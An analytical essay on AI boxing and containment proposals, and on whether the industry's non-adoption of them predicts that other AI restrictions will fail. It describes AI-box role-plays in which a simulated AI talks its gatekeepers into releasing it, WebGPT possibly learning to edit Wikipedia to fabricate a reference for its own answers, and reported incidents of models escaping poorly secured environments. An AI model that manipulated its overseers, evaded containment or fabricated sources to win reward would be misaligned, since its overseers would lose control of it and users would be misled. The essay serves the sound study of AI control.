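# How much the non-adoption of AI boxing tells us about other restrictions on AI

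## What AI boxing was and who proposed it

AI boxing is the proposal to isolate a powerful artificial intelligence, leaving it only narrow, supervised channels to people and other computer systems. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describes it as arranging the system's surroundings "so as to minimize its interaction with the outside world". People were discussing the idea on internet mailing lists by 2002, and philosophers and computer scientists worked it out in more detail over the next fifteen years. Some call it AI containment or AI confinement, and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats the three terms as synonyms.

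Boxing comes up in current arguments about AI policy because developers later connected their models to the internet, and some writers count boxing as a restriction that the industry abandoned. A restriction here means any rule, voluntary or legal, that limits what an AI system may do, what it may access or what people may use it for. Drawing a lesson from boxing about other restrictions requires knowing what the proposal was, which systems it covered, and whether the people who proposed it asked anyone to adopt it.

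### The parts of a box

The most literal part of boxing is physical. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a widely used description of boxing in *Superintelligence* (2014). The journal paper *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) condenses it to "physical or informational containment, limiting sensors and actuators". Actuators are the devices, such as robot arms, through which a machine acts on its surroundings. In John Danaher's summary of Bostrom's book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the builders put the AI in a container, let it act on the outside world only through a specific set of actuators, remove any device that would help it break out, and perhaps add a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Physical boxing also includes network isolation, as in an "air-gapped" computer, which has no connection to any outside network. *The AGI Containment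 Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) lists preventing internet access as the most obvious job of a container.

A machine that nobody can communicate with is of little use, so most versions leave one narrow channel open. In the early discussions, this was a text-only terminal. Roman Yampolskiy suggested a much tighter limit, allowing the AI only to answer a few multiple-choice questions. In the 2017 guidelines, the equivalent is a few yes/no questions, with the answers securely shuffled before anyone sees them.

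The person at the human end of the channel, called the gatekeeper, talks with the AI or watches it, and can let it out. Letting it out can mean connecting it to the internet, giving it control of physical equipment, or just ending its special supervision.

In a reset, a less familiar component of boxing, the operators restore the hardware to its original condition after each session so that nothing the AI stored during one test is available to it in the next. Babcock and colleagues made resets a formal requirement in 2016, and added that the AI should never have device access that would let it rewrite firmware, the low-level software built into the hardware.

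The "oracle" variant is based on what the system does. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, defines an oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". The *Oracle AI* entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, credits Bostrom with the name. Boxing is a separate idea, because it concerns how a system is confined, but in practice writers combine the two. Armstrong's *Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Oracle AI* calls oracles "confined AIs that can only answer questions".

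Developers can box a model at different stages, and it matters which stage a writer means. Test isolation means running a model in a closed computing environment, or sandbox, during training or evaluation. Deployment isolation means keeping the model boxed while people use it. If a company evaluates a model on machines with no internet connection and then releases it as a product that can browse the web, the company has practised test isolation but not deployment isolation. An oracle requires deployment isolation because it stays confined while people use it to answer questions.

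### The proposal in its own texts, 2002 to 2017

In a 1993 essay, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge discussed confining an AI and called it "intrinsically impractical". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who also opposed the idea, published a short dialogue in 2002 in which one speaker suggests keeping an AI in "sealed hardware" with a single communications channel to its original programmers, "until we were convinced it was safe". The other speaker replies that this might work for an AI less intelligent than a human, but that a "transhuman" one would persuade its keepers to let it out. When the first speaker insists that a gatekeeper can always say no, the other proposes that they act out the situation.

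Yudkowsky acted out the scenario twice in 2002, playing the AI both times. Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March and David McFadzean did in July. Yudkowsky would have had to pay Russell $10, and McFadzean $20, for keeping the AI in. The only rules fixed in advance were secrecy and a minimum of two hours. Babcock and colleagues later cited the exercise as one in which he persuaded his gatekeepers to release him, though neither side has to reveal anything beyond the outcome. After the second game, he wrote a protocol for anyone who wanted to repeat the exercise. The person playing the AI may not offer real money or favours. The gatekeeper alone decides whether to release the AI, must keep talking for the agreed time, and may resist by any means, including dropping out of character.

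He announced the games in *AI-Box Experiments*, a July 2002 post to the Extropians, a mailing list for people enthusiastic about transforming human life through technology. One member, Michael Wiik, called the protocol "ridiculous" and asked what would happen if the person playing the AI lied about accepting the rules. Yudkowsky (2002) replied on 7 July that the gatekeeper decides whether anyone has broken the protocol, because the gatekeeper is the one who must send the message saying "I let the AI out".

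Yudkowsky's intended audience was even narrower than the mailing list. He would play only against people who advocated a box for transhuman AI and said they could not imagine an AI persuading them. He described the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence". The exercise was a thought experiment with live participants, meant to challenge a belief about human willpower. In it, he did not ask AI developers to adopt boxing or to avoid it.

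David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, brought boxing into academic philosophy. He presented the idea of a "leakproof singularity" at the Singularity Summit in New York in 2009. The "singularity" here is a rapid escalation in which intelligent machines design still more intelligent ones. According to *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of the talk, he considered four routes to ever-greater machine intelligence and favored simulated evolution, in which AI systems would develop and remain confined inside a virtual world that humans create and monitor.

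In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) developed this into a full proposal. Builders would create AI systems in simulated environments whose laws prevent actions inside from having effects outside. They would observe the systems' behaviour and internal processing under many conditions, and only then decide whether to give them access to our world. His box is stricter than the one in Yudkowsky's dialogue because Chalmers wanted to stop information from flowing in as well as out. The gatekeeper would therefore have no text terminal, could observe the AI but not talk to it directly, and would have to keep information about humans away from it.

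Chalmers distinguished AI of at least human level from "AI+", which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", which exceeds us in intelligence roughly as much as we exceed mice. He recommended virtual worlds for the early stages of AI and AI+, but thought the full ideal was unattainable for AI++. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. He said he wanted to analyze ideas from non-academic circles philosophically and bring them to the attention of philosophers and scientists.

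His text is the closest of these to an instruction for builders. "We should certainly design AI in virtual worlds", he wrote. But the "we" is humanity in general, and he proposed no commitment that a laboratory could sign or a government enforce. He was also describing test isolation, a provisional measure with release as the hoped-for result. If the systems turned out to have undesirable properties, their makers could leave them in isolation, perhaps slowing the simulation down, since switching it off might amount to genocide if the inhabitants were conscious. If the systems turned out well, their makers could let them into our world.

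Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom took up the case that Chalmers had left aside, an AI that stays confined while people use it. Their paper, published in the journal *Minds and Machines*, is about superintelligence, and its abstract begins with the point that human-level intelligence is probably not an upper limit for machines. They set out to "analyse and critique various methods of control", of which physical security, or boxing proper, is only one. According to LessWrong's summary, they also considered how to measure an oracle's accuracy, which questions are safe to ask, and "utility indifference", a way of designing an AI's goals so that it has no stake in a particular event. In a companion paper, Armstrong was slightly more favourable to oracles, calling them "strictly safer than general AIs" and examining layers of precaution that builders could add.

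With *Superintelligence*, published by Oxford University Press in 2014, the proposal reached general readers. Bostrom was concerned with machines that far exceed human intelligence and with what people could arrange before the first one exists. *Superintelligence 13*, part of an online reading group's guide to the book, shows where boxing fits. He divided the means of control into "motivation selection", which shapes what an AI wants, and "capability control", which limits what it can do. Boxing belongs to capability control, alongside several other methods:

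- incentives, which make cooperation the AI's best option;
- stunting, which means running it with reduced faculties or information;
- tripwires, which shut the system down if it crosses some boundary.

Oracles appear in the following chapter, where *Superintelligence 15* lists them with "genies", "sovereigns" and "tools" as forms that a strong AI might take.

So Bostrom was comparing boxing with other methods, not drafting a rule for AI companies. The guide adds that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem to delay the problem of a superintelligence without resolving it, much as slower AI research would, and are useful while people look for something better. A reader who accepted this would have had reason to study boxing further, but no particular reason to demand it for the software then on sale.

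In 2016, Babcock and colleagues recast AI boxing as a computer security problem. Their paper, presented at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), addressed the people who might one day build AGI, meaning AI that performs about as well as a human at most cognitive tasks. They reasoned that the first AGI would probably be an experiment with bugs in it, and that its developers would need somewhere safe to test it. The container would have to block unintended channels, keep reliable logs, run checks that can halt the system, make every test repeatable, return the hardware to a clean state, and stop simultaneous experiments from passing information to each other. No existing software met all of these requirements, so most of the paper's practical content is a list of projects: adapting existing sandboxes, looking for vulnerabilities in machine-learning libraries, and putting a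 human security researcher in the AI's position to see what they can do.

They also graded containment by how much it burdens the developer. Light containment takes about as much effort as adopting a software library. Medium containment brings noticeable compromises in performance or convenience, and heavy containment severely hampers the work or the usefulness of the result. They thought the research of their own day needed no more than light containment, and they did not expect developers to adopt anything heavier. This makes it hard to treat boxing as a rule that the AI industry of the 2010s declined to follow, because the people who knew the proposal best were not asking that industry for more than light measures. The paper notes that standards have a long lead time and that researchers should begin to influence them early, but it does not draft one.

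The 2017 paper offers guidelines to safety researchers who would write the sandboxing software, though the word "guidelines" in its title sounds more like a rule. They cover matters such as which threats to plan for, how to trade security against ease of use, and which information to keep from the AI. When Babcock and colleagues say what developers should do, they mean, for instance, that the makers of a prototype container should supply source code and documentation good enough for others to use. Their examples of containment range from light (network firewalls, virtual machines and software sandboxes) to heavy (the shuffled yes/no answers and a data centre in a very inaccessible place).

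They said they were mainly concerned with AGIs under test in laboratory conditions. They saw containment as a tool for developing systems with sturdier protections, "not a long-term solution for AI safety". They named value learning and corrigibility as two such protections. In value learning, an AI learns what humans care about and pursues it. A corrigible AI helps its makers correct its mistakes, or at least does not resist them. An AGI with both properties, they wrote, "would not need to be contained".

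The two Babcock papers and Chalmers's article therefore concern test isolation. The speaker in Yudkowsky's dialogue who wants sealed hardware "until we were convinced it was safe" has something similar in mind. The clearest advocates of sustained deployment isolation are in the oracle literature, and they meant it for a superintelligence that nobody had built. A developer who gives a released chatbot access to the web has not practised deployment isolation, but that alone does not contradict most of what these authors recommended. It is harder to say whether the developer's testing before release was isolated and thorough enough to justify letting the model out.

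### Non-adoption and abandonment

None of these writers could impose boxing on an AI company, and none reported that a company had promised to use it. Several doubted that a box could hold a superintelligence, which helps explain why they didn't ask for a rule. They left a proposal, and a proposal can fail to influence what people do in two different ways.

Non-adoption means that somebody proposes a restriction and nobody with the power to apply it does so. Abandonment means that a developer or government adopts a restriction, by committing to it in writing or demonstrably practising it as a rule, and later drops or weakens it. Suppose a father suggests that the family keep phones away from the dinner table. If the others ignore him, the family has not adopted the rule. If they all leave their phones in the hall for six weeks and then gradually go back to bringing them to the table, they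 have abandoned it. Only the second case gives direct evidence about the rule's durability, which is the chance that a restriction, once adopted, stays in force. The first case shows that the suggestion did not appeal to the family, perhaps because it seemed a nuisance or because nobody thought phones at dinner were a problem.

The texts from 2002 to 2017 show that people proposed boxing. Showing that anyone abandoned it would require an example of a developer that had committed to boxing its models, or had regularly boxed them, and then stopped.

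## The argument that counts boxing as a failed restriction

In 2023 Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who campaigns for limits on AI, accused the AI industry of breaking a rule against connecting powerful models to the internet. Two years later Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that nobody should build superintelligence with today's methods, wrote that the idea of labs boxing their models had become outdated. These are the clearest statements supporting the view that boxing is a failed restriction, but neither names a developer that had promised to box its models and then stopped.

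### Tegmark's four rules

In an essay for TIME, Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, compared reactions to AI with reactions to the approaching asteroid in the film *Don't Look Up*. One of the complacent replies he discussed was "We've already taken all necessary precautions". Against it he set what he called the "conventional past wisdom" on avoiding an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever more capable successors. He wrote it as a "Don't-do-list" for powerful AI:

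- Don't teach it to code, because that helps it improve itself.
- Don't connect it to the internet.
- Don't give it a public API, an interface through which outside programmers can use the model in their own software, because some of them will have bad intentions.
- Don't start an arms race, because competitors will put speed ahead of safety.

Tegmark concluded that the industry had "collectively proven itself incapable to self-regulate" by violating all four rules. He believed the companies' leaders meant well, but that the race made it hard for them to resist commercial and geopolitical pressure. He was defending a proposed six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and wrote that "No player can pause alone."

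Tegmark's internet rule can mean limiting the information that goes into a model or denying the model a live connection. He explained it in the first sense, as "let it learn only the minimum needed to help us", much as Chalmers wanted to keep information about humans out of his simulated worlds. In a podcast interview the same month, *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*, Tegmark and Fridman discussed the danger of letting an AI visit websites, download things on its own and talk to people. There Tegmark treated knowledge of human psychology as a separate problem and credited that warning to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A developer who trains a model on billions of web pages and then runs it on a computer with no network connection has followed the rule as Tegmark worded it, but not as he explained it. The argument about boxing usually concerns the live connection.

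The rules also overlap. In March 2023 OpenAI introduced plugins, which let ChatGPT use a web browser and other outside services. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, responded in *GPT-4 Plugs In* (2023) that programmers with API access could already connect GPT-4 to almost anything with slightly more effort. Counting the internet connection and the public API as two broken rules therefore partly counts the same thing twice.

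### Yudkowsky and Soares on the box

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) discuss boxing in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page in the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They answer the title's question with "They won't." They recall that fifteen years earlier, sceptics dismissed the worry because "nobody would be dumb enough" to let an AI act freely. These sceptics assumed that developers would confine an advanced AI physically and digitally, and let it interact only with well-trained gatekeepers.

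Yudkowsky and Soares say they replied that complete isolation is easy but pointless. An AI whose computers were buried in a dozen metres of concrete would be safe, but it could not cure cancer or invent anything. Today, they write, the idea that labs might box advanced AI "seems rather quaint". Labs let their models run code and are trying hard to connect them to the internet. An AI that can read your email and use the web makes more money, and a company that held back would lose out to a more reckless one.

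They separately claim that boxing "wouldn't work" even if someone tried it. Suppose the AI may talk only to one person, Alice, who is supposed to build the technology it designs. She will have to do many things she does not fully understand, so in effect the AI acts through her. If this is right, boxing cannot make a superintelligence both useful and safe. But we learn little from it about how long a restriction will last, because how long people keep a precaution need not depend on whether it works.

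### The argument step by step

Put together and taken one step further, these texts give a general argument about restrictions on AI:

1. Isolation was the expected safeguard for powerful AI.
2. Developers connected their models to the internet anyway.
3. They did so because connected models are more useful.
4. The same pressure acts on every restriction.
5. So other restrictions on AI will fail too.

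Neither text goes all the way to the end.

| Step | Kind of claim | Tegmark | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation was the expected safeguard | Historical | Yes, as "conventional past wisdom" | Yes, as the sceptics' forecast |
| Developers connected their models anyway | Historical | Yes | Yes |
| They did so because connected models are more useful | Causal | Partly; he blames commercial and geopolitical pressure | Yes; they add profit and competition |
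| The same pressure acts on every restriction | Causal | Not stated | Not stated |
| Other restrictions will fail too | Forecast | No; he thinks people can still slow down | Not stated; they allow for "a radical change of course" |

Historians could check the first two claims against what people wrote and what companies released. The causal claims are harder to check because developers may have had other reasons for not adopting boxing, such as doubt that it works.

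The argument's weakest step is the one from boxing to every other restriction. Commercial pressure against a restriction doesn't always defeat it. Airlines would save money by doing fewer maintenance checks, but they keep doing them, partly because regulators can ground their planes. A guest in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025) similarly said that history disproves the idea that people inevitably build any technology that promises enough profit and power. If no law or promise required developers to box their models, the boxing case shows only how they responded to commercial pressure when little counteracted it.

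Boxing also limits an AI's usefulness more than most restrictions do. On Yudkowsky and Soares's own account, it cuts off the channels through which an AI does anything useful. By contrast, a company that stops its chatbot from explaining how to make nerve gas loses very few paying customers. So if developers connected their models to make them useful, we should expect restrictions that sacrifice more usefulness to be adopted less often. This is a weaker conclusion than the argument's last step, that restrictions fail in general.

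### A failed forecast and a failed restriction

The word "expected" in the first step is ambiguous. A mother who expects her son home by ten may be predicting that he will be back by then, or she may have told him to be. If he comes in at midnight, either her prediction was wrong or he broke a rule, depending on which she meant. People who argue from boxing often confuse the conclusion that a restriction failed with the conclusion that a forecast failed, the forecast being that developers would isolate advanced AI of their own accord.

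Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the forecast failed. They never say that developers had accepted a duty to box their models, and their conclusion doesn't depend on it. If sceptics predicted that companies would isolate advanced AI and companies connected it instead, the sceptics were wrong, whether or not any company had considered boxing. A reader commenting on *GPT-4 Plugs In* had a similar disappointment on a smaller scale. This reader had become somewhat more optimistic after reading about OpenAI's safety research the week before, but then found that the plugins were "the exact opposite of what I expected". The reader doesn't mention any promise that OpenAI had broken.

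Tegmark's talk of rules and violations suggests the other conclusion, that a restriction failed. For that to be true, boxing must have been in force at some point, which makes the two conclusions hard to combine. Suppose several companies had kept their released models isolated for five years and then connected them. The sceptics' forecast would have been right for five years, and we would have learned something about how long such a restriction lasts. If no company ever isolated a released model, the forecast failed completely, but no restriction was in force, so nobody could observe how long one would last.

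The evidence that sceptics made this forecast is weaker than it looks. Yudkowsky and Soares do not name any of them. In the podcast interview, Tegmark retold a joke from a tweet by Yudkowsky. In the joke, people call him stupid for worrying, since developers would obviously keep a really strong AI off the internet, and then the developers decide to make a chatbot. Both accounts come from Yudkowsky, who was on the other side of the debate. The older texts show that some people recommended a box, but not that they predicted companies would use one.

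It is also harder now than in 2023 for a sceptic to argue that chatbots are not the advanced AI that the forecast was about. *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures* (Kervin, 2026) reports that the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and more than 400 colleagues want models capable of hacking to be offline by default. They would have little reason to ask for this if developers were already doing it voluntarily.

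Anyone who says that no developer would be foolish enough to take some future risk is making the same kind of prediction as the failed forecast about boxing, and should have a better reason than that the risk is obvious. How much that failure should change an estimate is a separate question, but the failure is mainly evidence about what developers do when they are free to choose.

### Whether there was a rule to violate

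A developer can violate a rule only if the rule applied to it. Many people think it unwise to shop for food while hungry, but someone who does so has not broken a rule. Tegmark's "conventional past wisdom" sounds like similar advice. In the interview, he said that safety researchers had for years been calling these items the most dangerous things to do with an AI, which amounts to a warning.

People who passed the list on described it differently. *Summary*, an EA Forum post about the interview, uses the phrase "violating all the reasonable safety norms", but also says that researchers had "recommended avoiding" teaching AI systems to code. The actor George Takei wrote in his newsletter piece *Four Don't Dos That We Already Did With AI* that "we already missed the boat on some key chances" to keep the technology in check. Takei's wording fits the evidence better than Tegmark's, because missing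 a chance to take a precaution is non-adoption.

Part of Tegmark's conclusion still holds. A company can fail to regulate itself by never setting a rule, as well as by setting one and breaking it. If he is right that connecting these models was dangerous, the industry's failure to hold back is a fair reason to criticize self-regulation and to want outside rules. But it is weak evidence that such rules would fail once in place.

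The best reply on Tegmark's behalf is that unwritten norms can bind people. People who push into a queue know they have broken a rule, even though nobody signed an agreement against it. If AI developers shared and followed such a norm against giving models internet access, they had adopted a restriction in practice, and they abandoned it when they connected their models. But this reply works only if the people who build and release models shared that norm.

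Several kinds of evidence would show that developers had such a norm:

- They kept capable models offline when connecting them was feasible and profitable, and gave safety as the reason.
- They said beforehand that connecting a model would be wrong.
- The first company to connect one made excuses or tried to hide it.
- Other developers accused that company of breaking a shared understanding, or it paid some price, such as losing staff or partners.

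Evidence from the time of the first connections or earlier is worth much more than later recollections, because people who dislike how things turned out can easily remember a rule that nobody had stated.

One early case, WebGPT, is evidence against a settled norm of keeping models off the internet. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-based web browser. Some people concerned with AI safety thought this was one of the worst directions the field could take. Others thought that keeping models off the internet added very little safety and would be a poor norm to promote. They disagreed about whether the norm was worth having, not just about how it applied to this case.

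Comments on *GPT-4 Plugs In* support the same conclusion. One reader wrote that Yudkowsky convinced technology optimists that boxing would not work, the optimists stopped bothering with it, and safety advocates were then surprised. The reader found it strange to complain about this when "no one ever said 'this needs to happen.'" Another described an earlier plan to train a model on data without information about humans or computers, test it in a sandbox, and sell only products such as art and games. According to this reader, safety advocates who heard the plan said it might delay the danger a little but would not contain the most extreme superintelligence. These are the memories of a few forum users, while Tegmark remembers years of warnings. Both could be accurate, since a researcher can warn that something is dangerous without asking any company to promise not to do it.

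The scientists who signed the October 2026 letter explicitly demanded isolation, after incidents in which models got around poorly secured environments and reached outside systems. A Ukrainian news report, ВолиньPost's *«Хрещені батьки ШІ» і 406 науковців закликали негайно відключити штучний інтелект*, counts 406 signatories from 34 countries. The signatories consider companies' voluntary commitments insufficient and want an international body to set standards. Scientists therefore no longer treat isolation as a quaint idea, even if developers still do. If companies refuse, that will be another non-adoption, but a more informative one than the first, because this time a large group of experts will have asked them directly.

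## Whether any developer isolated its released models

Nobody has identified a developer that kept its released models boxed as a rule. A few cases come close enough to need checking, because if even one developer did this, the industry would have had a practice to abandon.

Three kinds of evidence could show that a developer adopted deployment isolation. The most direct would be a written commitment, such as a clause in the company's safety policy. Consistently isolating its models would also count, if the developer could have connected them but chose not to for safety reasons. A public statement of intent is weaker evidence because the company may never follow through, but dropping an announced plan would still be a retreat from isolation.

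### WebGPT's limited browser

In December 2021, about a year before ChatGPT, OpenAI researchers explained in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) why they thought it was safe to connect an early model to the web. The model was a version of GPT-3 trained to answer questions by looking things up. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Human judges preferred the best version's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

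The model worked through a text-only browser. At each step, the software gave it a written summary containing the question, the visible part of the current page and a few other details. The model replied with a single command to search Bing, click a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, go back, quote a passage or stop. The software ignored anything else the model wrote. The model had no record of earlier steps except what was in the summary. In the main evaluations, it could take at most 100 actions per question. It then wrote its answer from the passages it had quoted.

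The model had live access to the web, both during training and while answering questions. The researchers did not let it fill in forms. They wrote that with forms, the model could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer. Even if no human had demonstrated this, the model could discover it by chance during reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results, and the training would then probably strengthen the behavior.

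Nakano and colleagues judged the risk of WebGPT exploiting real-world side effects to be "very low", for two reasons. The model could affect the outside world only by sending searches and following existing links. A sufficiently capable system might find a way to gain further powers, but WebGPT's abilities seemed "far below" what that would take. They cited *Crystal Society*, a science fiction novel by Max Harms, for such an escape, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the dangers of much more capable models. So they knew the literature on boxing and were not claiming that web access is harmless in general.

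The first reason is less reassuring than it looks, because following a link can do more than fetch a page. Under the web's technical standards it should change nothing, but one commenter on the project pointed out from experience that many websites ignore this, and that following a link can log a user out, delete a file or ban somebody. WebGPT therefore had a little power to act on the world, and it was safe largely because it wasn't clever enough to use that power.

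WebGPT was only partly isolated. Its short list of commands resembles Bostrom's restricted set of actuators, but the software carried out each command without a gatekeeper's approval. Because WebGPT was a research prototype rather than a released product, it cannot show that OpenAI abandoned deployment isolation. It is better evidence about whether OpenAI had a written policy of keeping its models offline. Under such a policy, the researchers would have needed an exception, and their discussion of live web access would have been the natural place to mention it. They instead justified the access on its own merits, without mentioning an exception.

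People who followed the boxing debate noticed the project. One asked in an online forum whether OpenAI had now let GPT-3 out of the box, and what could be learned from it. Another replied that the only reason OpenAI had not released an artificial general intelligence (AGI) was that it did not have one yet. The broadest conclusion in the discussion was that people who talk about boxing should accept that the organisations able to build AGI do not box their systems.

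That is a lot to conclude from one prototype with a search-and-click browser. But the critic made this judgement at the time, about an industry that had never adopted boxing. Even this critic did not accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise.

### ChatGPT offline, Bing online

The best candidate for a consistent practice of isolation is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022 without web access. Many users did not realise this. In *Misconceptions about large language models*, the programmer Simon Willison described people pasting in a web address and asking for a summary, because the chatbot appeared able to read the page. ChatGPT went about four months without web access, until OpenAI introduced plugins in March 2023.

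Boxing an AI means limiting its contact with people as well as keeping it offline. Anyone who opened an account could talk with ChatGPT, and users could publish what it wrote or use their own computers to run the code it wrote. No gatekeeper supervised these conversations in the way the boxing proposals described.

The offline period may have had an ordinary technical cause. A language model takes in text and produces text, and connecting it to a browser requires extra work, so a company with no policy on isolation could easily release an offline chatbot first and a connected one later. This explanation is weaker for ChatGPT, because by the end of 2022 OpenAI had already built a browser for another model, WebGPT, and could perhaps have given ChatGPT something similar. Still, anyone who calls the delay a safety practice would need to show that OpenAI said at the time that it was holding the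 browser back as a precaution. Neither Tegmark nor Yudkowsky and Soares cite such a statement, though they had good reason to.

OpenAI's earlier commercial product, an API for GPT-3 offered from June 2020, fits the idea of a practice of isolation even less well. One commenter later recalled that within a few weeks somebody had connected the model to a command line, which controls a computer through typed instructions, and tried to make it run by itself. A developer that sells access in this way leaves its customers to decide what the model's output controls, including whether to keep it away from anything important.

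In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot to the public in its Bing search engine, "plugged directly into the internet", as the forum post *AGI in sight* put it. *AGI in sight* guessed that the model might be GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet announced. Microsoft confirmed this in March, in a statement shared on another forum in the thread *GPT-4 announced*.

The public first used GPT-4, the model that prompted Tegmark's complaint, in a product that searched the live web. OpenAI offered the same model in ChatGPT the following month and announced the plugins shortly afterwards. There was hardly any time for a practice of isolating GPT-4 from the public internet to form, and nobody had followed such a rule for a few years and then dropped it as too burdensome.

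It has remained normal since then for released models to have internet access. In October 2026, scientists called for models capable of hacking to be offline by default, which would be a new release policy rather than a return to an earlier one.

### Statements that sound like a plan to isolate

Two statements from OpenAI's researchers come closer to boxing than anything the company did with its products. In the first, the WebGPT paper, Nakano and colleagues wrote that the more capable a model is, the higher the "burden of proof of safety" should be before it gets web access, even during training. They also suggested tripwire tests to detect early on whether a model is exploiting its surroundings.

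This is a sensible principle, and a company could turn it into a restriction. It would have to say which abilities trigger a stricter standard, what evidence would meet that standard, who decides, and what happens to the model in the meantime. The paper specifies none of this. A developer could follow the principle and still connect every later model, as long as it claimed each time to have met a higher burden of proof. Critics who found the proof inadequate could accuse the developer of poor judgement, but not of dropping a commitment to isolation.

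The second statement appears in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), a blog post by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. They hoped to build AI systems that would help with alignment research, the work of making AI systems follow human intentions. They thought language models suited this job partly because the models do not pursue goals of their own in the world. They added, "To do alignment research they don't need unrestricted access to the internet."

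Readers disagreed about what this meant. In the comments on *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, a post by Hilton, one of the WebGPT researchers, one commenter took the sentence as a plan to limit the models' influence by keeping them off the internet, which they considered close enough to boxing. Another could not think of anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic who was interested in extensive boxing, and knew of only a small minority at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. This commenter suggested a different interpretation, in which developers box a system during training to help make it safe, then connect it once it is in use.

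The wording of the blog post favours the sceptic. OpenAI could say that a system doesn't need unrestricted internet access and still decide to provide it. The word "unrestricted" also leaves room for restricted access, which WebGPT already had. In the next paragraph, Leike, Schulman and Wu name future versions of WebGPT, a model built to browse the web, as a possible foundation for their research assistants. They also planned to give outside alignment researchers access to any model that proved useful. Even if the sentence did express an intention to isolate, it covered systems for one kind of research, not the chatbots and APIs that OpenAI sold to everyone else.

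The two commenters' impressions of who favoured boxing are second-hand. One thought that the laboratories were relying on something like it, but both were guessing at the companies' intentions from conversations and a sentence in a blog post. If any of the three companies had published a promise to isolate its released models, that would have been the obvious thing to quote in this argument.

### Restricting users and restricting connections

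Some restrictions on released models resemble isolation because they keep a model away from most people. *AISN #77*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that OpenAI launched its model GPT-5.6 in July 2026 after a preview limited to "trusted partners" (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The US government had asked for the limit so it could assess the model's capabilities. It had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of concerns about their cyberattack capabilities.

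Companies followed these restrictions, but the rules governed who could use a model, whereas boxing governs what the model can reach. Trusted partners might connect a preview model to their email, their code and the web. A boxed oracle could in principle answer questions from the whole public, as long as the questions and answers passed through a narrow, supervised channel.

Isolation for secrecy also resembles boxing but does not count as an adopted policy of it. An organisation that handles confidential material may run a model on a network with no outside connection, to stop its data from leaking or outsiders from breaking in. The same model can be browsing the web for other customers. To count, the isolation would have to be the developer's rule for the model, not one customer's arrangement.

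### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) has the strongest claim of any company to have held back a powerful AI. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded it in June 2024. Its founding announcement, which Dataconomy reproduced, called it the first "straight-shot" laboratory, "with one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". People took this to mean that SSI would not release weaker models along the way. Eight months later, Fortune (2025) found that it still had nothing ready for the market.

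SSI presents this plan partly as a safeguard against commercial pressure. A company that sells no chatbot does not have to match a competitor's web browser, so the plan removes one of the incentives that Yudkowsky and Soares blame for connecting models to the internet.

But a developer can withhold a product without boxing it. SSI could release nothing while its staff run a model that browses the web, writes software and sends messages, or it could keep every experiment on an isolated network. Its public silence is consistent with either. In a statement on its website, quoted by Fortune, the company promises to "advance capabilities as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, but the quoted statement doesn't mention what a system may connect to during development or after release.

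SSI also plans to produce a safe superintelligence, and presumably to let people use it. Deployment isolation is a way of using a system whose safety remains in doubt, so SSI won't need it if the plan succeeds.

So far SSI has kept to its plan. In July 2026 it gained access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin computing platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). The next month, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported a possible launch by the company, which had by then raised $7 billion. But SSI had released no model, API, product, paper or public demonstration by 26 November 2026, 29 months after its founding, according to FutureSearch's forecast *What form will Safe Superintelligence Inc.'s (SSI) FIRST public release take* (2026). The forecast gives a 40% chance that this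 will still be true at the end of 2028.

Sutskever's position has become less strict. FutureSearch reports that in an interview he said even the straight-shot approach involves gradual release. If SSI now releases a series of intermediate models, critics could fairly say that it weakened its announced plan, but this would be a restriction on release rather than boxing. The 29 months of silence are also hard to interpret as evidence of durability, because nobody outside the company knows whether it has had anything worth releasing, and a company can easily hold back a product it doesn't yet have.

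### What a failed search can establish

Failing to find something is informative only to the extent that the search would have found it if it were there. Looking in the fridge and seeing no milk is good evidence that there is none, while glancing into a crowded garage and seeing no screwdriver is much weaker evidence.

A prominent public promise to isolate released models would be easier to find, because companies publicise their safety commitments and critics quote them when companies fall short. Tegmark was accusing the industry of violating rules, and the people who objected to WebGPT were looking for signs that OpenAI took isolation seriously. A written promise would have greatly strengthened their case, but none of them produced one. This is good, though indirect, evidence that the best-known developers had not made such a promise by the time they connected their models.

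A less prominent commitment would be easier to miss. The first places to look for one are OpenAI's 2018 charter and the main developers' safety frameworks. A clause in any of them that promised to isolate deployed models would overturn the conclusion about written commitments. A promise to run dangerous tests in a closed environment, or to protect a model's files from theft, would not, because neither would isolate a model in use.

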